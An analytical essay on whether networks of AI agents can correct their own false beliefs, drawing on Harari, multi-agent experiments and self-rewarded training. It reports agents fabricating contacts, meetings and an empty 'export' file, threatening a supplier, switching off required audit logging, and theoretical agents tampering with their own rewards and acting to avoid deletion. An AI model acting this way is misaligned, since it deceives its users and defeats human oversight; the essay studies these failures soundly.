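Even if a model's words refer to real things, its claims about them may be false. Somebody who says that Augustus was born in Athens is wrong because the statement refers to Augustus, who was born elsewhere. If a model's words referred to nothing, it could not be wrong about the world. Showing that an isolated AI system's words refer is therefore no reassurance about the system, because it shows that the system is capable of error.

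In the same interview, Harari gives the example of portraits of Jesus. He says people have produced billions of them and they look alike everywhere, yet none is authentic because nobody knows what Jesus looked like. They are still portraits of Jesus. Their resemblance comes from a tradition of painting, but someone who compared a thousand of them without knowing this might take it as good evidence of what he looked like.

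The same caution applies if separately trained models represent things in similar ways. They may do so because they describe one world, or because they learned from the same writers. Similarity between a model trained only on photographs and one trained only on text would be better evidence that they describe one world, because photographs are not copied from writers. It would suggest that both models had learned something general about how the world looks. But all the agents in the tea shop could have learned this and still not know that the shelf was empty on Wednesday.

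### What a child learns from the floor

Harari's argument centres on self-correcting mechanisms, which let a person, an animal or an institution identify and repair its own mistakes. In *Nexus* he contrasts science, where they are strong, with the Catholic Church, where they are weak, and he blames weak ones for calamities like the witch hunts. In his talk he proposes new institutions that can identify dangers from AI as they arise, since nobody can foresee them all and write rules in advance.

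He also says there that an entity with such a mechanism does not have to rely on the environment to correct it. His example is a child who learns to walk by falling down, getting up and trying something else. But the child discovers her mistake by hitting the floor, which is part of the environment. She then changes her next step herself. Correcting an error requires both information about it and the ability to act on that information, and only the ability can come entirely from within.

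Elections, another of Harari's examples, let people remove a government without violence, but they count opinions, and voters may share the government's mistake. They correct a bad economic policy only because voters have to live with its effects. The Philosophics blog post *Reflections on Chapter 6 of Harari's Nexus* argues that his belief in self-correcting human institutions shows "more faith than rigour". The criticism has some force, because courts and experts spread the belief in witches before other courts and experts abandoned it. But it does not favour AI networks, because they learned from human records and report to human institutions. If those institutions correct themselves less well than Harari thinks, AI networks start from a worse position.

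Human and machine networks may also fail at different points. The researchers who studied β amyloid in muscle paid little attention to contrary data that was in print for years. A group of agents could rewrite all its records within minutes, but it would have no reason to do so until it received evidence that they were wrong. So an AI network's more urgent need is often a source of contrary evidence, and a rule that the agents may not explain that evidence away.

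### Checking AI with AI

Harari told the podcast Possible that self-correction is slow and that AI is developing too fast for it. He said that by the time people understand one version of the technology and its effects, it has changed ten times, and that societies are still struggling with the social media algorithms of ten or fifteen years ago. He fears here that people will be too slow to correct their mistakes about AI. This differs from the fear that AI systems will be unable to correct their own mistakes, but the two are connected because people are one source of correction for an AI network.

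The speed at which a network produces claims affects how many errors remain uncorrected. Suppose a network makes 10,000 claims a day, of which 100 are false, and reviewers have a 10% chance each day of finding any given false one. The number of uncorrected errors levels off at 1,000, when reviewers find 100 a day, as many as the network adds. If the network produces ten times as many claims at the same error rate, and reviewers still have a 10% chance of finding each error, the backlog rises to 10,000. If the extra volume reduces that chance to 1%, the backlog rises to 100,000.

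Hoffman asked whether AI could speed up the correction as well. He said that wherever technology presents a challenge, people should see whether technology can also provide the solution. Harari agreed that this was their main disagreement. He replied that if we do not know whether a technology is trustworthy and ask the same technology to find out, we seem to be "caught in a kind of loop", because we then have to ask how we can trust the AI doing the verifying.

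If AI checkers found half of the remaining errors every day, and 1,000 new errors appeared daily, the backlog would settle at 2,000. But if 5% of the new errors were ones the checkers would make themselves, and therefore never catch, those would accumulate at 50 a day. After a year there would be about 18,000 of them, compared with 1,900 errors that the checkers could catch.

| How the network checks its claims | Uncorrected errors |
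|---|---|
| Reviewers find 10% a day | 10,000 |
| Reviewers cannot keep up and find 1% a day | 100,000 |
| AI finds half each day and shares none of the errors | 2,000 |
| AI finds half each day but shares 5% of the errors | about 20,000 after a year, and rising |

Hoffman is right that the AI checkers help. Even with their shared errors, they leave the network with far fewer uncorrected false claims after a year than overwhelmed reviewers would. But Harari is right about the errors that remain, since about nine in ten are claims that every checker would approve, and the network's own tests would therefore show almost no errors.

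People who employ auditors face the same loop, since they have to ask who audits the auditors. One way out is to test the checker on cases where the answer is known. If somebody plants 300 false claims and the checker finds them all, we can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of errors like those. But people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. To find false claims that they believe and the checker accepts, they would need outside checks, such as counting the stock on randomly chosen shelves.

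Another of Harari's examples supports Hoffman. In 2016 the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go, with a strategy that experts had ruled out. Harari says that tens of millions of people had played Go for more than 2,000 years and had explored only a small part of the game. AlphaGo could expose the players' shared mistake about what was worth trying because the rules of Go determine the winner regardless of what players or spectators believe, so no second AI had to certify the result.

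Harari's own answer to the loop is for people to build trust among themselves. He told Hoffman they should do so partly because AI systems will learn from what humans do, not from what humans tell them to do. Trust would make it easier for governments and companies to share evidence of failures and act on it, but it cannot replace that evidence.

Hoffman thinks a worldwide agreement to slow AI down is impossible and prefers alliances of willing countries that work on correction while AI development continues at its current pace. He and Harari differ partly over timescales. Harari joked that people in Silicon Valley mean about two years when they refer to a long time.

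### How long a network can afford to be wrong

Harari told Gardels that a network that ignores reality completely will collapse, and that a country that ignores physics will build a bomb that does not explode. This concedes to his critics that reality eventually corrects even a closed network, but it leaves open how much error the network can survive in the meantime.

Harari's historical examples suggest that an information network can survive despite delusions or weak self-correction. He calls the Catholic Church perhaps the most successful institution in history, despite or perhaps because of its weak self-correction. He also argues in *Nexus* that the delusions of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did not necessarily weaken them. The German case is poor evidence, since the regime lasted twelve years and lost the war it had started. The Soviet Union lasted nearly seventy. Harari told Gardels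 that it collapsed because its overloaded centre made errors and had no mechanism to correct them, so the economy kept getting worse.

These statements about the Soviet Union are compatible because the beliefs served different purposes. Nuclear scientists took orders from experts in communist ideology, as Harari says, but the ideologues had to leave them free to get the physics right, because a failed test would have been obvious. False beliefs about class faced no such test and helped the regime command obedience. Errors about the economy fell in between, because they did real damage, but it built up over decades and officials could blame it on something else. A network can therefore be powerful despite many false beliefs if it avoids the few errors that would quickly destroy it.

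The more money a company has, the longer it can keep a false belief. If the belief loses it £1,000 a week, a company with £10,000 in reserve will be in trouble within ten weeks, but one with £1 million can keep the belief for about 19 years. The same applies to a network of AI agents, except that the reserve belongs to whoever pays for the computers. An owner would soon notice if agents trading with the owner's money kept losing it. But agents that write risk assessments could be wrong for as long as the owner kept paying, particularly if the owner judged them by the number of assessments they produced.

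Collapse is also a poor way to correct an error. When a network fails, the harm it did to people remains, and its successor may start from the same records. Harari made a similar point about the Industrial Revolution on the podcast Possible. Societies experimented with ways to run an industrial economy, and the period brought imperial conquest, totalitarian rule and nuclear weapons, which optimists overlook when they compare 1800 with today and find nearly everyone better off. He would give humanity a C minus for how it handled that period, and he doubts that a C minus would be good enough for AI.

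## What groups of AI agents came to say and believe among themselves, 2024–2026

Harari predicts what AI systems will do once they deal mainly with each other. Since 2024, researchers and companies have put groups of language-model agents in a similar position. Most of these groups did not form false beliefs about the world. Some settled on a convention, and others drifted into talk that made no definite claim. In one case, though, four agents spent days looking for something that one of them had made up.

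### Agreeing on a letter

In the naming game, agents score points only by agreeing with each other. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes experiments in which groups of 24 agents played this game. All the agents in a group used the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random and showed each the same ten letters in a random order, and each agent chose one. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see what had happened in its own last five games, but its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group.

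The agents received no information from outside the group. Pairs seldom chose the same letter at first, but with three of the four models the whole group was using one letter by the 15th round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters. The shared letter is a convention, so the agents cannot be wrong about it. Harari would presumably consider it a very small example of an inter-computer reality.

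All the letters were equally good, but some won much more often than others. Groups given the whole alphabet always settled on A, because nearly every agent chose it in its first game. But groups also developed preferences that their members did not start with. When Ashery and colleagues offered only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is too close to half to count as a preference. By the third game they chose it 56% of the time.

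Ashery and colleagues traced this to how the model responds to failure. An agent that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M in its third game 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Once M was slightly more common, agents that chose it matched their partners more often, and an agent that had just succeeded almost always repeated its choice. So groups came to favour M, although nobody could have predicted this from an agent's first choice.

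The researchers also tested how firmly a group keeps its convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. In comparable experiments with people, such a minority takes over when it reaches about 25% of the group. Among the AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In that test of 48 agents, 2% is a single agent. Any other agent would have met it in only about one game in 47, so the group must have given up its letter very readily. Some Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any outside pressure.

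This matters little when agents are only choosing letters. But if a developer scored agents for agreeing on the answer to a factual question, the same process could lead them to agree on whichever answer the model tends to return to after a disagreement. Ashery and colleagues did not test this, and evidence about the question might outweigh such a slight tendency. If one persistent agent can win a group over, one that has the right answer can also easily correct the group.

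### Two copies of one model

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models, which reports tests of them, describes a loop that was just as closed but had no scoring. Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them an open-ended instruction such as "You have complete freedom". After that, each copy had only the other's messages to respond to.

In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the 30th turn most conversations had moved to themes such as cosmic unity. Many included Sanskrit, strings of emoji, or blank space in place of words. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this, and said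 it had seen no other state like it.

Jake Eaton, who interviewed Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, described the two copies as converging in "some sort of feedback loop". A tendency that is hardly noticeable in one reply can become extreme if each reply builds on the last. As an illustration, if enthusiasm could be measured and rose 10% with each reply, the seventh reply would be about twice as enthusiastic as the opening message and the 30th about 17 times as enthusiastic. This fits Anthropic's observation that copies free to end the conversation usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they had rarely reached the spiritual stage.

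Some of what they wrote looks like a claim about the world. One conversation began with questions about the copies' own nature, and halfway through, one copy wrote that they had become "living proof of consciousness's self-transcendent nature". The model's statements on the subject were too inconsistent to count as a belief, so the conversation doesn't show a belief growing stronger through repetition alone. Eleos AI Research, which interviewed the model for Anthropic, found that small changes to the prompt could make it insist that it was a person or largely dismiss the idea that it had any welfare to consider. Without such prompting, it said it was uncertain.

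There is also no agreed outside check that could settle whether Claude is conscious, so nobody can show that the statement is false. The later turns, with their emoji and blank space, contain no claims. The conversations are therefore poor evidence for self-reinforcing fictions. They are better evidence that a model in a closed loop can drift far from where it started, in nearly the same direction each time.

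Giving the model a task did not always prevent this. In automated tests where it had a specific job or role, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. In one of these tests, which tried to provoke dangerous behaviour, the model began by planning a criminal network with encrypted equipment and coded dead drops, and ended with lines such as "The gateless gate stands open." It had a goal throughout, but nobody depended on the result, so drifting off task had no practical consequence.

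### A shop with real customers

Real customers provide more resistance. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and kept notes on the business. Customers messaged it on Slack, and staff from Andon Labs, which created the simulated vending-machine test, restocked the shelves.

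Claudius made things up even though people who wanted something from it gave it information all day. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. On 31 March it reported a conversation about restocking with a Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family.

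The next morning, Claudius said it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff. Then it noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes describe a meeting at which the security staff told it that somebody had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. It told employees about this and went back to running the shop normally.

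No such meeting took place. Claudius dropped one false belief by adopting another, and an observer who judged it only by its behaviour would have concluded that the corrections had worked. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or what ended it. It acknowledges that the set-up was somewhat deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when its messages went through Slack. The case involves only one agent, so it is weak evidence about networks, but it shows that people can contradict an agent's false belief within hours without correcting it.

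A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a later phase with newer models and more agents. An agent named Seymour Cash now managed Claudius, setting its targets and discussing strategy with it in a separate channel. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, they celebrated growing the business from nothing to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline" across four continents in under 13 hours. Although the $527 may have been correct, the claim of an infinite pipeline was false. It does not seem to have led anyone to order stock.

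The channel was probably close to a closed loop at night, when few people were around. Anthropic compares these chats to the conversations in its system card. It eventually stopped the chats with firmer instructions, which suggests that this kind of drift is easy to prevent once someone notices it.

The manager's approvals were a more serious problem. Anthropic had added the manager, Seymour Cash, partly to stop Claudius giving away money. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and granted about eight times as many. Anthropic explains that the manager and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and so shared many blind spots. Approval from a second agent was therefore little evidence that a decision was sound.

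The same thing happened when an engineer asked to lock in a price for onions to be bought in January. Both agents liked the idea, and Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds. Another employee then mentioned a 1958 American law that bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the deal. Having a second agent had not prevented the mistake, but one relevant fact from outside was enough to correct it. The agents dropped the plan easily, perhaps because nothing in their own records contradicted the new information.

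People can also supply false information. When staff voted on a name for the manager, one of them told Claudius that an entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone then suggested the name "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive. Who runs a business is a matter of convention, so a factual error about the vote was enough to make Mihir chief executive briefly, until the project's organisers overruled the result.

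One of the most effective changes was a rule that Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. The rule worked because the prices and delivery times on suppliers' websites did not depend on what Claudius, its manager or an insistent customer wanted.

### The list of 93 people

The clearest case of a fiction that nobody planted comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, retells what happened in mid-2025, when four agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up.

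Claude Sonnet created an empty file named as an export of the 93-person mailing list, instead of saying that there was no list. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for the contents for four days, and Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. People repeatedly told the agents that there had never been a list, but the search continued until somebody stepped in. By then each agent had spent more than eight hours on it.

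This is a self-reinforcing fiction in the full sense because the claim was false, the agents acted on it, and they counted as further evidence a file that existed only because of the claim. Two of the usual explanations do not fit. The agents came from different companies, so they did not all share one model's mistakes. They were also not fully cut off, since people were present and telling them the truth. The agents discounted this correct information, as Gemini 3 did with the date.

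It is also a single incident, retold as an illustration, and does not show how often such things happen. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may notice sooner that a file is empty. The incident only wasted time, but an invented entry that survived four days of human correction could have done much more harm if the agents had been handling medical records or payments.

### How a stored error comes to look like confirmation

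Reid and colleagues use the mailing list to illustrate what they call shared-understanding drift. Agents that work in a shared environment keep adapting to each other, and over time their common vocabulary, habits and records may stop matching the facts or their assigned task. This can happen even when each agent reasons correctly from the information it has. They distinguish drift from a cascading failure, in which one agent's error passes to the next, and from false consensus, in which agents come to agree on a wrong answer. As they define it, drift has no identifiable first error or moment of decision.

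The mailing list fits this definition awkwardly because it plainly began with one error. Reid and colleagues treat it as a cascade that turned into drift. Their term also covers both false beliefs and new conventions, which we need to keep apart. Agents hold a false belief when they treat an empty file as a real list. If they gradually change what they mean by "urgent", they have made a new convention, and they may end up doing a different job from the one they were given.

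*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's false belief can reinforce itself. The agent stores an early error as an assumption, later finds that assumption in its memory, a summary or a tool's log, and takes it as corroboration.

Suppose an agent thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and then hears it from a source that is right nine times in ten. The agent should now be 90% confident. It saves a note, and another agent copies the note into a summary. Later the first agent reads the original message, the note and the summary, and counts them as three independent sources. Each multiplies the odds by nine, so the agent becomes 99.9% confident without learning anything new.

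The damage shows when somebody tries to correct the claim, for example when a person who is right 19 times in 20 says it is false.

| Items the agent counts as separate sources | Confidence in the claim | Confidence after one person denies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 32% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 81% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 4 | 99.98% | 99.7% |

An agent that counts correctly always stays in the first row, and one reliable person can change its mind. An agent that has counted three copies would need to hear from three such people before it thought the claim more likely false than true. This may explain why the agents in the AI Village ignored people who knew better, although nobody measured how confident the agents were.

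Reid and colleagues recommend labelling which items in a shared store an agent has generated and which somebody has verified, and periodically checking the facts agents rely on against an outside source. Li and colleagues propose software that keeps the evidence for each change of belief and limits or rejects changes with weak support. Records of origin would keep an agent in the first row of the table. They would not show whether the original source was right, so the agent would still need the outside check. The labels' reliability also depends on whatever assigns them, and if Claude Sonnet had marked its own empty file as verified, the label would have made matters worse.

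### Deleting the copies

Researchers have mostly measured how easily agents can be talked into a wrong answer. According to Reid and colleagues, the usual tests do not measure how hard it is to correct a false belief once an agent has accepted it. Chidichimo (2026) comes closer to this in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* by asking what keeps such a belief in place.

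Chidichimo used logs from Terrarium, a simulated environment in which agents coordinate through shared message boards. The agents were trying to schedule meetings, and adversarial agents falsely claimed that one participant would be travelling all week. The agents then answered a survey about whether this person was away. He analysed 265 cases in which an agent accepted the claim and 975 in which an agent was exposed to it but did not accept it, so agents accepted it in only about one in five cases.

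To estimate how much each message contributed to the false answer, he had another language model read the conversation with various messages missing and noted how the probability of that answer changed. He then selected a small set of messages whose removal should eliminate most of the support for it. In the 220 cases that qualified, he asked the original agents the question again, with and without those messages.

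| What the agent could read | False answers |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 58% |
| Everything except the single most important message | 50% |
| Everything except a random set as large as the selected one | 41% |
| Everything except the selected messages | 2% |

The conversations averaged about 17 messages, and the selected sets averaged about eight. Deleting one message did little because others made the same claim. In 188 of the 220 cases, any one of several messages was enough to support the false answer. Random deletion did so badly for the same reason. If four of 17 messages repeat a claim, deleting eight at random removes all four only 3% of the time.

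The false beliefs were less firm than the first survey had suggested. All these agents had accepted the claim, but when Chidichimo asked again with the same conversation in view, 18% of the answers were correct and about a quarter were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Correct answers rose to 80% once he removed the selected messages, partly because an agent with no reason to think somebody is travelling will say that they are not. The rise shows that the messages had been sustaining the error, but not that the agents could have weighed true reports against false ones.

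Because the adversaries both planted the travel claim and repeated it, the experiment cannot show how often agents invent such claims, or whether the misled agents would have kept this one going without help. It does show that repetition can sustain a claim once it appears in several places, and that deleting one copy hardly helps. This probably does not depend much on who wrote the first message, since an agent reads the same words either way. The mailing list remains the better evidence for a fiction that started without an adversary, though it is a single case.

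Chidichimo also ran two simulated tasks in which nobody planted anything. In the first, agents exchanged reports about a software update and were required to leave audit logging on. They switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions, most often when they had an incentive. He analysed 485 of these violations and found redundant support in 61% of them. When he deleted the most important message in the redundant cases, agents still broke the rule 93% of the time. So agents can build up this kind of mutual support without an adversary, although breaking a rule does not require a false belief.

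In the second task, agents could approve requests only after an independent desk had confirmed the applicant's identity and authorisation. They made 1,800 decisions and never broke the rule. The desk's outside check may explain this result, but the two tasks also differed in other ways, and the second rule may have been easier to follow.

The method finds the messages that support an answer whether it is true or false, so deleting them is not a general cure. Chidichimo tried it on recorded games of Among Us, where players vote on who is an impostor. When he removed the support for votes that had correctly identified an impostor, agents repeated those votes only 54% of the time, down from 92%. Someone therefore has to know which belief is false before deleting anything, and the messages may not contain that information.

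The copies are harder to find in long conversations. In controlled tests, Chidichimo's method reduced violations from 47% to 3% in 100-message conversations, but only to 21% in 200-message ones. One reason was that when three messages made the same point, the method removed only one of them. When GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model, chose which messages to remove from the same 200-message conversations, violations fell to 2% or less. Either method would have far more to search in a case like that of July 2026, when an independent investigation found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

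## Training on self-made rewards and on outside checks, 2011–2026

The false claims in these groups of agents were in messages and files, so somebody could find and delete them. Training can put a false belief into a model's weights, and every copy of the model then starts each conversation with it. The reward determines which answers training strengthens. A reward based on an outside check tends to remove the errors the check detects, but one based on the model's own answers can make an error permanent.

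### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an ideal agent would do if it could control its own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. The agent can program the box to change anything it observes. Initially, the box passes everything on unaltered.

The agents differ only in what they value. Each one considers every computable world that fits what it has observed so far and chooses the action with the highest expected value. No real computer could do this, but assuming it means that mistakes in reasoning cannot explain the result.

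A reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show 1 every time. Suppose it thinks the box exists with probability *P*, and that it would earn an average reward of *r* without using it. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would earn a perfect reward in a world with no box. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

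*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

An agent that normally earns 0.5 would start once it was two-thirds sure that the box existed.

A goal-seeking agent counts its goal as achieved when it observes certain things, and each step of delay halves the value of achieving it. If the box can display those observations three steps sooner than real work could produce them, the agent will use the box once *P* is above 1/8. A prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to show the same thing at every step, which it can predict without error.

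Only a knowledge-seeking agent mostly avoids using the box. Its goal is to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and it learns nothing about the world behind the box from a display it programmed itself.

The word "delusion" is slightly misleading, because these agents use the box only after correctly concluding that it exists. The reward-seeking agent can leave all its other observations unaltered, so it may know a great deal about the world even though its reward doesn't depend on it. That knowledge could matter if something outside could delete or rewrite the agent. Ring and Orseau show that the agent would then behave as though its only task were to survive, because an interruption would end its run of perfect rewards. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they observe, so they stop receiving information about the world.

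In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard noted that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. He also thought the knowledge-seeking agent was too specialised to be a general remedy, since people build agents for many different jobs. He proposed defining an agent's aims in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. A stock-keeping agent built this way would value tea on the shelf but not a picture of tea, if it knew where the picture came from, though it could still be wrong about what was on the shelf.

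### Self-play with a referee

A system can train entirely on its own output and still have an outside check. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. The AlphaGo program that beat Lee Sedol had learned partly from human games, but AlphaZero started with only the rules. The rules determined who won, so if the program overrated a move, it tended to lose games with it and learned to play it less often. This check covers only positions that come up in play, so if both sides overlook the same reply, no result reveals the mistake.

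*Absolute Zero* (2025) applied a similar idea to language models. The model writes short Python programs and sets itself problems about them, such as predicting a program's output for a given input. A computer then runs the program, and the model earns a reward if its answer was right. It also earns more for setting problems that it can solve only some of the time, which keeps the problems from becoming too easy or impossible. The self-taught models used no existing problem collections, while the comparison models had trained on collections ranging from 2,000 programming problems to 484,000 problems in mathematics and programming.

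"No data" describes only this stage of training, because the model had already learned from a large amount of text. The check is also narrow, since running a program can show that it outputs 12 but not whether the program is useful.

### Putting the answer to a vote

No program can check the answers to most questions, and somebody has to pay for an answer key. *TTRL* (2025) and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) both replace the key with the majority vote described earlier, taken among a model's own answers, and repeat the vote as training changes the model. Because this needs no key, developers can train a model on the same questions they will use to test it.

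Training a model on the majority vote of its own answers often works at first, because the vote can be more accurate than a single attempt. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 25 attempts is right about 85% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 15% of the time.

The gain is therefore limited. Suppose a model is right half the time on a set of 100 questions, and its most common answer is right for 65 of them. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises from 50% to 65%. A developer could fairly report a large improvement, but the model would now give the same wrong answer every time to each of the other 35 questions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that, under this reward, the probability of the answer the model initially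 favours converges to 1, whether or not it is true.

Suppose a model answers a question with one wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. Each training step multiplies the probability of the rewarded answer by *e*^0.5, or about 1.65, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the reward goes to the most common answer, the wrong answer rises from 0.45 to 0.74 and the total to 1.29, so its new share is 57%. If a reliable checker decides the reward instead, the right answer gains in the same way.

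| Training step | Majority rewarded: wrong answer | Majority rewarded: right answer | Checker's verdict rewarded: wrong answer | Checker's verdict rewarded: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| 1 | 57% | 31% | 36% | 52% |
| 2 | 69% | 23% | 27% | 64% |
| 3 | 79% | 16% | 19% | 75% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 99% |

After ten steps both models give one answer 99% of the time, so anyone who judged them by their consistency would trust them equally.

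The error also gets harder to repair. By the tenth step, 32 attempts have only a 17% chance of including at least one right answer. If a developer added a checker at that point, it would usually find nothing to reward. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that this happens in practice, and that the right answer can disappear early in training.

Because a real vote uses a limited number of attempts, the answer the model ends up certain of can also depend on luck in a few early samples. With 64 attempts, the right answer in this example would have roughly a three in ten chance of winning the first vote. A win would put it ahead by 52% to 36%, and later votes would then tend to favour it.

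### The same answer in every box

According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), majority-vote training can help at first and then collapse as training continues and the model learns to exploit its own labels. In mathematics, models usually put their final answer in a marked box, and the program that counts the votes reads only the box. *Co-rewarding* (2025) suggests that a collapsed model keeps putting a wrong answer there that matches its other attempts. Much like the prediction-seeking agent with its blank screen, a model that answered "1" to every question would earn the full reward, because its attempts would always agree.

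The reasoning before the boxed answer remained mostly intact. The collapsed models also did about as well as before on tests of programming and general knowledge, so a developer using only those tests would miss the problem. When the reward was the model's confidence instead of a vote, the model failed differently, concentrating its probability on a very small set of tokens.

A constant answer in the box is hardly a belief, because it is unconnected to the reasoning above it. The wrong answer that rises from 45% to 99% is much closer to a self-reinforcing fiction, because the only evidence for it is the model's own repetition, which the training program counts as proof.

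Several methods from 2026 try to stop the vote from reinforcing wrong answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces TTRL-Guard, which tracks the leading answer's share of the votes on each question and how often the lead has recently changed. It uses these figures to intervene before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. But in the example above, the leading answer's share grows at a similar rate under either reward, so the figures can show that a model is settling on an answer but not whether the answer is true. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* likewise says that such safeguards reduce the bias but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

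Developers can also make the model try more varied answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* proves that this cannot correct a wrong majority if the method treats all answers alike, because the most common answer stays the most common. For example, if the wrong answer's share falls from 79% to 60% and the right answer's rises from 16% to 30%, the wrong answer still wins the next vote. The right answer does remain available if a checker is added later.

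*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check the answers, which adds information from outside the vote. Suppose a program confirms every right answer and no wrong ones, and each confirmed attempt counts as two votes. The right answer's 40 votes then become 80, and it beats the wrong answer, which has 45. But the model may misread the question before it writes the program. The program would then confirm the wrong answer, which would win by 90 to 40.

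The problem extends beyond mathematics. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* notes that researchers also compute rewards from a model's own attempts when adapting models that choose physical actions from images and instructions.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaZero team, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that AI was entering an "era of experience". They expect agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, with rewards measured in the world, and less from human text and people's opinions of their answers. This is a direct reply to the fear of isolated AI, because they predict that AI systems will have more contact with reality as they rely less on people.

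Evidence from self-play supports them where actions have quick and clear results. But an agent learns only what its reward measures. Ring and Orseau describe a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, which soon learns to drive in circles. Its sensors are accurate and it has no false beliefs about its movements, but its designers wanted it to explore, and the reward did not measure exploration.

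An agent can also stop collecting the evidence it needs. In another of their examples, the world briefly deletes an agent whenever it takes a certain action. An agent that values its survival will eventually give up the action for good, so it will never find out if the action later becomes safe. The doctors in Zollman's model likewise stopped learning about a good treatment when they abandoned it after a few bad results.

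An agent's experience also includes what people tell it. In Project Vend, a staff member got a false election result accepted simply by reporting it. An agent in constant contact with customers gets plenty of new information, but it still needs a way to check what they say.

### What a proof checker covers

Mathematics has an unusually strict outside check in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and rejects any proof with a gap. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why using one computer program to check another is not circular. The kernel follows fixed logical rules, whereas a language model works with probabilities, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. Programmers have also written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one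 version is unlikely to be in the others.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they made up 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

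OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

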